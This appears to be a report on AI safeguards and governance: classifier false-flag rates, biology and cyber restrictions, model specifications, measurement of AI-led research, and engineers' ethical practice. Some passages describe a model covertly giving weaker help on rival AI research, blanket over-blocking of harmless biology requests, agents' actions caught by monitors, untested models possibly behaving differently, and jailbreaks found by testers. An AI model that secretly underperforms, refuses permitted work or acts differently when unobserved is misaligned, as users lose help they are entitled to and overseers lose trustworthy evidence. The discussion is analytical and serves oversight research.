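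The company also has to decide how to respond to a flag. If it wants a person to review every flagged request for ten minutes, the first classifier alone would create work for about 210 full-time reviewers, and the two checks together for about four. The company could also block the request, send it to a weaker model, or ask the user for more information. A false flag harms the user much less if it leads to a slightly worse answer than if it leads to an account suspension.

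The average also doesn't show how false flags are distributed among users. Suppose half of the 10,000 false flags from the first classifier fall on chemists, who make 50,000 of the daily requests. The classifier would then interrupt 10% of their requests and only about 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall rate would still be 0.1%, and most of the company's customers would never notice a problem. Engineers can measure the rate for each group if somebody asks them to.

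Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of detectors. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and would add roughly 1% to computing costs. For the invented company with 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 5,000 unnecessary refusals a day. The first version's increase of 0.38 percentage points would have meant 38,000 additional refusals a day.

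The other kind of error, letting a prohibited request through, is harder to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), the paper on the same system, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers. No attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is good evidence about the methods these testers tried, but it doesn't measure the share of real prohibited requests that get through. In the invented example, reviewers would have to read about 700,000 unflagged requests to find one of the 14 that escaped both checks.

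A safeguard's error rate can also change because the rule changed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that this was partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to build attacks that exploit them. Some requests that the old system had blocked correctly would have counted as false flags under the new rule. The change also made commercial sense. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models had told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

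### When research looks like misuse

Biology is especially difficult because good and bad projects can involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research.

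When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and had Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities, answer them instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected this to frustrate honest users. Anthropic preferred frustrating them to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

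Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe the harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Developers recruit people such as chemical weapons specialists partly for this kind of knowledge. Engineers then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company reported that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but didn't say what share it missed, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

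The improvement mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. A more precise classifier can separate a biology student from a weapons maker only if they ask different things, so it can't separate a vaccine researcher from a weapons maker who types the same words.

Anthropic applies some safeguards differently depending on who is asking. In 2025, it exempted some users from its classifiers after its staff checked whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they followed company policy, and how well they protected information. It now has verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security worker named Helton describes how Anthropic's coding tool refused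 his request and how he got approval a few days after registering. According to Anthropic, the security programme has had three levels of access since 6 October 2026.

Verification moves the burden onto people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy. At launch, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, was available only to a set of American organisations, so an honest researcher in Nairobi had to wait for reasons unrelated to her request. Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. Vetted users still need monitoring, partly because a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory might get access immediately.

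### Published specifications of model behaviour

Developers use classifiers to check a model from the outside, and they also train the model itself to follow written rules. OpenAI publishes many of these rules in its Model Spec.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules from OpenAI come first, and neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users can override them. Below them are defaults, which the model should follow unless somebody asks for something else. The model may mock a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it may not help a user make a bomb. Too much caution can also violate the Model Spec. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

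Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. Representatives of several departments, including research, engineering, policy and legal, approve the final version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. One extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and another removed advice that only older models had needed. An engineer who tests a new model against last year's text may mistake a policy change for a fault in the model.

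OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always comply. The document usually describes behaviour that the company hopes to reach within about three months, and training can fail or teach something unintended. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

Those percentages depend on several choices. The automated grader scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Counting a 5 as well could have raised the results. The grader was also GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. When the rules are public, other researchers can run their own tests, and *SpecEval*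 (2025) offers a method for comparing models with their developers' published specifications.

### Do categories distort moral questions?

Sorting requests into allowed and prohibited can look like a crude way to handle questions that people have argued about for centuries. Examples include whether a model should help a novelist write a convincing racist, or tell a frightened teenager something her parents would want to keep from her. A label records the decision but not the reasons for it. Whoever writes the labelling instructions decides for millions of users who had no say, and a classifier that agrees with the labels 99% of the time can make those decisions look more objective than they are.

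OpenAI argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. A model instructed only to be helpful and safe would still answer some requests and refuse others. It would follow some rule learned from its training data and the habits of individual labellers, but nobody could read that rule or propose a better one. Two users with the same problem might get different answers. OpenAI also accepts that written rules can't capture everything that matters, such as how well a model communicates uncertainty.

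This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but it doesn't show that the right people are writing them. Consistency is also harmful when a rule is wrong, because the system will turn away the same vaccine researcher every time. Sending unusual cases to a person helps, as long as the company pays for enough reviewers and lets them make exceptions to the category.

Users also need to know when a company has applied a rule to them. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker help with developing rival frontier models, and that users wouldn't be told when this happened. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) on his blog. After strong criticism, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could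 Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether. He could argue this because Anthropic had put the rule in writing.

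## How does engineers' work reach lawmakers and the public?

Much of what lawmakers know about frontier AI comes from measurements made by engineers, many of whom work for the companies that sell the models. A government can't test everything itself, and some facts, such as what millions of customers ask a model to do, are visible only to the company.

### Technical AI governance

Some engineers work on the information and tools that governance needs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), the field's founding survey, defines this work as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The definition excludes work that only makes a system safer. An engineer who trains a better classifier for bomb-making requests is doing safety work, but she is doing technical AI governance if she builds a way for an auditor to check the classifier's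 error rate without reading users' conversations.

Engineers' work can help policymakers notice a problem, choose between responses, or enforce the response chosen. For example, an engineer who follows progress in video generation can warn that convincing deepfakes are coming. Reliable tests that outsiders can run without seeing a model's internals make third-party audits more practical. Policymakers sometimes favor a technical measure before it is known to work. Many liked the idea of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, although it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted.

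Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by six capacities.

| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Opening usage logs to researchers |
| Verification | Checking a developer's claims | Confirming what a company used its chips for |
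| Security | Protecting models from theft and tampering | Preventing theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical procedures | Translating a policy goal into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Predicting future developments |

The first four apply separately to data, computing power, models and deployment. Some of them conflict, because giving many outsiders access to a model makes it harder to secure. Others can be abused. For example, hardware that reveals a secret training run could also let a state spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. The survey takes no position on which policies are desirable. In a talk also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall described the technical work as "strictly in service of" political and other solutions.

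Measurement, auditing and verification give policymakers different kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that human experts review 95% of the changes to its training software. An engineer can measure this by counting reviews. An auditor can compare the count with the company's records and ask whether a reviewer who approved 300 changes in an afternoon really reviewed them. Verification would also require showing that the records are complete. A legislator who asks only for "an audit" may get none of these checks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, therefore counts an audit requirement only if the rule identifies what the auditor must examine.

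The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that governments increasingly expect assurances that nobody can get by observing a model's behaviour. Even if a model does nothing harmful in a thousand trials, the test can't rule out a tendency to behave differently when it isn't being tested. The paper proposes extending the voluntary access that some outside testers already have before release, so that they can also examine a model's internal workings. It doesn't propose new legal mandates in the near term. The proposal is modest given how far current tests fall short of what governments expect, but a mandate would do little good until somebody knows how to carry out the inspection.

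### From conversations to an economic index

Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, estimates what people use the company's Claude models for. It is probably the best-known product of societal impact research at an AI developer. According to Anthropic (2026), the data come from conversations on Claude.ai, mostly with consumers, and from businesses that connect their software to Claude. Models match the conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people in each occupation do, and produce grouped results so that staff don't need to read individual chats.

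The first edition also classified 57% of usage as augmentation, in which a person works with Claude, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task directly, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then head of policy, told Axios that society needed this information and that Anthropic wanted to contribute data.

Later editions compare places with a usage index:

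usage index = (a place's share of Claude use) ÷ (its share of the working-age population)

Anthropic's September 2025 report scored each country by dividing its share of total use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the use and 1% of the population would score 2. Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2. India had the second-highest total use in the world but scored only 0.27, so a minister could cite the same dataset to argue that India is ahead or behind in AI use.

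In a January 2026 edition, Anthropic accounted for failures by weighting the tasks in each occupation by how important they were and how often Claude succeeded at them. Suppose a job consists of two equally important tasks and people use Claude for both. A simple count would give the job an exposure of 100%, but if Claude succeeds at one task 80% of the time and at the other 40%, the adjusted exposure is 60%. The Decoder reported that counting failures also cut Anthropic's forecast of AI's effect on productivity roughly in half. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its product look less powerful.

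The index can't show how many jobs AI has destroyed. It covers only one company's users, who may differ from other companies' users, and a conversation that matches a lawyer's task may come from a student. Employers in a highly automated occupation may also hire more people if cheaper work brings in more customers. The labels can also be wrong. For a related study of its coding tool, Anthropic had a model classify each session and then compared the labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. This is a good check on that label, but it reveals little about the accuracy of the "planning" label, because planning leaves no such record.

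Anthropic has made the index's data public. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used the index to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates work from those in which it mostly assists, and found that employment of young workers had fallen in the first group. Economists with no stake in Anthropic can bring such research to legislators, which makes it more credible, but the research still depends on how Anthropic classified the conversations. Laws or regulations based on the index are harder to identify.

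### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Anthropic's engineers have also measured how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This matters to governments because a developer whose models do most of the research might improve them faster than anyone can regulate them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much of the research AI does, and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that such evidence came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases".

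In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that rates research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with full autonomy. The research group Epoch AI had earlier divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how automated each one was on a similar scale from 0 to 5. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any area.

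Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model might overstate AI's role because a transcript records every step the AI took but not the conversation in which a researcher had the idea. If a company replaces the rating model between measurements, the change may also account for part of any rise. Having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings would help detect both problems, although employees have their own biases about who led the work.

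The 26% figure is also easy to confuse with a speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI instantly finishes 26 days' worth of the work while nothing else changes. The project now takes 74 days, so it runs 100 ÷ 74 = 1.35 times as fast. If people spend ten days checking the AI's work, the speedup falls to 1.19. But it could be much larger than 1.35, because Claude helped with more than 90% of the work in some way. We can't tell from the index alone which of these estimates is closest.

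METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined speed more directly, using non-public information from the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

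Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reason that makes sense whether a company fears a race or wants to win it. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

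The measurement could still matter for Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But Anthropic applies the policy, and her reading isn't binding.

### The routes to a rule

Engineers' work reaches lawmakers and the public most regularly through system cards. The law now requires some reports, but often doesn't specify their content. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't list which facts about that use to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes some, including how long models work without human direction, what share of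 changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Engineers could get most of this information from logs, if the logs are kept.

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. These help readers learn how attackers work, but they are a poor way to estimate the number of attackers because a company with poor detection will report fewer cases. Consultation responses and testimony usually pass through policy staff, who choose the figures that support the company's recommendations. Testimony at least lets legislators ask follow-up questions, though these go to an executive when an engineer could often answer them better.

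Standards work is slower and more technical. OpenAI hopes to supply one measure. Sam Altman has suggested that perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, could help developers establish the shared standards they promised under the White House accord of September 2026. An engineer who defines a measure at this stage may have more influence than one who testifies later, because the definition determines which models a limit would cover.

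People also carry knowledge between companies and governments. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its American counterpart in 2024. Such hires know how a developer can make a test look better than it is. They may also bring the industry's assumptions into government, particularly if they expect to return to industry.

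No law on frontier AI stands out as having demonstrably changed because of one of these measurements. Showing this would require an earlier draft, a result that reached the drafters, and a change that they attributed to it. The effects on companies are better documented. British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses in unreleased versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards.

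Outside reviewers can influence a company's risk report, but the company decides what to do about any criticisms that remain. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the danger from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then wrote a second review that took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, still found that the argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. It also cited METR's own work on how hard it is to get accurate answers from staff surveys.

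### Who controls what gets published?

A developer that measures its own effects on society has a conflict of interest, though it isn't always clear how that might bias the results. A high figure for AI-led research may frighten voters and impress investors. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic published its figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation and slower development, and President Trump had rejected the idea. The figures supported Amodei's case and also advertised Claude. That doesn't make them false, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurement.

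A company can publish only accurate studies and still mislead people by leaving out the unwelcome ones, which is harder to detect than falsification. A 2025 dispute over OpenAI's economic research concerned this kind of selection. In December, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. The same people said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he reportedly described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

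OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist the year before and had since expanded the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also expected to build solutions, because it was an actor in the world and not only a research institution. The reply doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a team can publish on more subjects and still hold back particular findings. The allegation is also hard to confirm, since it rests mostly on unnamed sources and the public can't see the papers that OpenAI supposedly didn't want to publish. A public list of studies, made before anyone knows the results, would be better evidence than either side's account.

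Independent evaluators also have conflicts of interest, though weaker ones. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, and AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It also needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

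Companies sometimes disclose information even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki published internal measurements that gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he thought the urgent need for shared safety standards outweighed that disadvantage.

### Explaining results and promoting the company

In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the trade publication Marketing Brew found AI companies advertising for people to communicate their safety work. OpenAI wanted a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on its Intelligence and Investigations team to help produce safety publications and threat reports, choose which details matter, and explain technical work without losing precision. OpenAI took the listing down before the article appeared.

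Other companies' roles were closer to public relations or sales. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sought a senior manager to prepare messages on sensitive questions about security and copyright. Anthropic had advertised for a "head of GTM [go to market] narrative" to tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI".

OpenAI's job listing mixed explanation with promotion. The company wanted someone to help people understand "the uncertainties that remain", which is honest explanation. It also wanted that person to identify the "narrative thread" and show the impact of its safety efforts, which assumes that they had an impact. These purposes conflict when a result is bad. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks in one test and 60% in a more realistic one. An honest explanation has to include the 60%, but someone promoting the company has a reason to lead with the 95%.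 A communications lead could do either under this job description, so engineers need some right to object when a summary of their test leaves out the worse number.

### What the engineer has to get right

An engineer whose work may reach a legislature has to define what she measured precisely enough that others can't easily change its meaning. Coverage of Anthropic's figures on computing for safety work shows how quickly the meaning can change. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing used for AI research went to safety work, as did about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg described this as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". Safety research is broader than monitoring, and a company's computing resources include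 the machines that serve its customers, so a politician who quoted the Bloomberg version would misstate what was measured.

Engineers also have to state uncertainty where people will see it. METR's best-known chart, which investors follow closely, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which Lee (2026) found by hovering over the dot on the chart (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's David Rein stressed that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. A reader who saw only the dot could conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated, although the data were also consistent with no change in the trend.

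The hardest part may be saying which conclusion a measurement doesn't support, because people often want that conclusion. In August 2026, an automatic monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made. That low rate alone doesn't support the reassuring conclusion that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions, because a monitor that misses most of them would also produce a low rate. To check, engineers would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

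Perplexity has a similar limit. OpenAI's models have improved steadily on many tasks since 2023, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have about the same perplexity. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and most of the progress in those years came from later stages. A law that capped perplexity would have treated the two models as roughly equal. An engineer would have helped the law's drafters more by explaining this before they chose the measure than by calculating perplexity more precisely.

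## What happens when engineers take up ethical questions in their daily work?

Engineers notice ethical problems in AI more often than they did a few years ago, but many of these problems remain unsolved. Some engineers don't know how to solve them, and others lack the time, support or authority. Learning about policy and ethics helps with the lack of knowledge but much less with the other obstacles. Nearly all the research on this subject concerns responsible AI at ordinary technology companies, so it may not describe safety teams at frontier developers very well.

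### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of peer-reviewed studies on people who build AI in industry. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and other collections, and then checked the papers' references and later work citing them until they found nothing new. They read all the papers without using generative AI. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the notes into themes.

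Researchers have found clear signs of progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers didn't think that fairness or explainability had anything to do with their work. In later studies, even people without responsible AI duties could explain why these things mattered. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so the later samples may have included more interested volunteers. Vaast reduced that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought that people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

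In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by accident or start an informal check after talking with a colleague. Since 2023, researchers have found teams with regular procedures for fairness testing, and some practitioners now have performance targets that include good documentation. Many practitioners in recent studies also use fairness toolkits and adapt them to their own products, whereas those in early studies had often never heard of the toolkits researchers showed them.

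Laws seem to influence what practitioners notice. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and they often attributed this to EU rules. Privacy, the area with the most established regulation, ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. A law may therefore teach engineers to look for one kind of harm without making them better at finding harms that no law covers.

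The obstacles have lasted longer than one might expect given this progress. Of the 161 papers, more than 120 report that practitioners lacked expertise or training, more than 120 report that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work, and more than 100 describe tools or guidelines too abstract to use. These counts show how often researchers came across a problem, but not how many practitioners have it, because a paper presumably counts the same whether three or thirty participants complained.

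The lack of knowledge can be quite technical. In several studies, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't understand the difference between the measures in them. Suppose a company uses AI to screen 100 men and 100 women for a job. Fifty of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The system passes 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which gives these results:

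- share of men who pass: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%
- share of women who pass: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- disparate impact (the women's rate divided by the men's): 20% ÷ 40% = 0.5
- equal opportunity (the gap between qualified men and qualified women): 80% − 80% = 0

The system is perfectly fair by equal opportunity but looks unfair by disparate impact, because women pass half as often as men. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between them requires knowing why fewer women count as qualified. If the company treats a career break as a lack of experience, the second result could hide the real problem. In a 2023 study, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

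Engineers often struggled to explain their results to managers and compliance staff, and people trained in law, ethics or design also struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could follow. A company that teaches its engineers about policy but teaches its policy staff nothing about engineering addresses only the first of these gaps in knowledge.

Even well-trained people often had to follow product teams' schedules, which left time for only superficial checks. Some of their colleagues avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources. Most responsible AI tools test a finished model's output and offer little help with earlier decisions, such as how to define the problem or label the data. Standard fairness software, designed for systems that sort things into categories, is also poorly suited to a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user.

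### How strong is this evidence?

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two reported controlled experiments. The research therefore shows what practitioners see as obstacles much better than it shows what would happen if a company removed one. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher that their employer gave them no time than to admit they didn't understand the work.

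The samples are also narrow. Deng and colleagues report that 130 of the papers, about 80%, included participants from the United States, although they put the figure at 38% elsewhere in the review. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that qualified for the review, which gives them expertise but also some stake in the field's importance.

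For safety engineers, the most important limit of this research is that most of the studies concern older AI systems that predict or classify things. The reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and that researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next.

### Engineers who saw no problem

A company can have good procedures for responsible AI (RAI) and still get very little from them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation that had templates, training and a governance team that coached its data scientists. The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions there in 2023, and interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists. They had planned to improve the organisation's procedures, but found that most people outside the governance team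 weren't really using them.

In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

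Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Most well-known stories about AI bias involve race or gender, so people whose projects involved neither may have assumed they had nothing to consider. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it led them to try a different approach instead of another template.

They built a program that writes short stories about harm that a participant's own AI system could cause. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps a disabled employee who depends on it. The program starts with a description of the system and matches types of harm with people who might suffer them, including people developers tend to forget, such as producers whose films a recommender never shows to anyone. It then writes a story for each match, makes the stories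 less predictable and more concrete, and selects the two with the most severe harm.

To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues recruited 29 practitioners. They advertised the study as one about machine learning evaluation, because people uninterested in ethics were unlikely to volunteer for an ethics study. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without stories and then with two. Some got the more surprising stories, and the rest got ordinary AI-written stories of about the same length.

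| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the surprising stories, the participant agreed that a model could overfit to English and serve other programmers badly, and said "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI". The participant had thought of such faults as problems with the tool, so the change was partly in terminology.

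The difference between the two groups is large, but it was measured in effort and ideas during a single session with a researcher present. Extra time can be a sign of confusion, and participants spent some of it reading, since they could ask for more stories. A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. The program favours severe and surprising harms over likely ones, so it could lead an engineer to spend a week on a far-fetched disaster and neglect a common fault.

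The evidence for lasting change is thin. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. All six who had read the surprising stories described changes, such as stricter data labelling or more safety checks, while none of the other three had yet made a concrete change. People who had done something may have been more willing to answer. (Experiments on teaching ethics to engineers raise the same doubt about whether the effects last.)

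### Four causes of inaction

Suppose a company sells software that takes notes during medical appointments, and the software makes more mistakes when patients have strong accents. Four of the company's engineers could leave the problem unfixed for different reasons. Ana has never compared the error rates for different accents. Ben has compared them, but he doesn't know how large a gap is acceptable or whom to ask. Chloe knows how to fix the problem, but she has two days left and her bonus depends on the launch. Dev has measured the gap and asked for a delay, but the head of product refused.

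The patients get the same bad notes in every case, so a survey that found only that engineers "fail to act on ethical concerns" wouldn't help the company much. A course might help Ana and Ben, but Chloe and Dev probably already know what it would teach.

| Cause | What knowledge can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the problem | A lot, if it relates to the engineer's own product | A reason to look |
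| Not knowing what to do | A lot, if anyone knows the answer | Suitable tools and a specialist to ask |
| Lacking time or reward | A little, by making the work faster | Staff, longer schedules and different targets |
| Lacking authority | A little, if a rule supports the engineer | A right to stop the work, or a manager who listens |

People can miss an ethical problem even when they care about doing good. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone has a moral purpose. One participant combined travel histories, addresses and financial records to find signs of trafficking, but had almost nothing to say when asked whether such indicators could contribute to racial profiling. Another, who had an academic background and built tools for police and border agencies,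 warned about biased training data and surveillance. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that people learn from their profession which harms to look for. An engineer might therefore learn more about potential harms from a week with people in another field than from another course in her own.

Some engineers see an ethical problem but don't know what to do about it. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven interviews and a survey with 51 responses. Two-thirds of the survey respondents rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely critical to responsible AI. Yet about 30% never worked with experts from fields such as ethics or law, and only about 4% always did. More respondents gave their organisation's ethics training the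 lowest possible rating than the highest.

Murali Rani and colleagues recommend what they call H-shaped competence, a high level of skill in two fields, one technical and one ethical. They then discussed their findings with four people who work in AI development. All four liked the idea but considered it desirable, not a requirement. One pointed out that not every technical person would want to become an expert in ethics, and another said that doing both jobs well would be hard. A third thought it more practical to understand basic ethical principles and know whom to consult about a dilemma, which is close to what this report calls working knowledge.

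The study best supports the claim that many people value outside expertise and rarely get it. It doesn't show that people with both kinds of expertise make better decisions, because it didn't compare them with anyone else. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, LinkedIn and online forums, and about half of the survey respondents worked in software development but didn't specialise in AI.

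Whether engineers have time for ethical work, or are rewarded for it, depends on what their company pays them to do. According to *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, a University of Manchester summary of research done there, workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they already understand. Caroline Jay, who supervised the research, concluded that the infrastructure of AI ethics is "largely aimed at the wrong level". The researchers want companies to change how projects run from day to day, including how people raise concerns and who has to deal with them. Jay's conclusion fits the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, which had plenty of ethics infrastructure but put client deadlines first.

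Researchers have known about the lack of authority for years. In 2019, Metcalf, Moss and boyd wrote about the people who "own" ethics in technology companies. Some practitioners were told to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for harmful bias. Widder and colleagues, cited by Do-Ngoc and Carmel, later found that even the "license to critique" is unequal within a development team. A junior engineer may see the same flaw as the team's leader but have much less freedom to point it out.

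The anti-trafficking projects show how much authority affects whether developers can act on their ethical conclusions. One team building a tool for workers considered collecting photographs to help distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs could put workers at too much risk and left them out. Another developer concluded that building a tool for detecting forced labour required long contact with the people it would affect. The developer's fellowship provided no money, connections or mandate for that, so the developer never finished the prototype and lost motivation.

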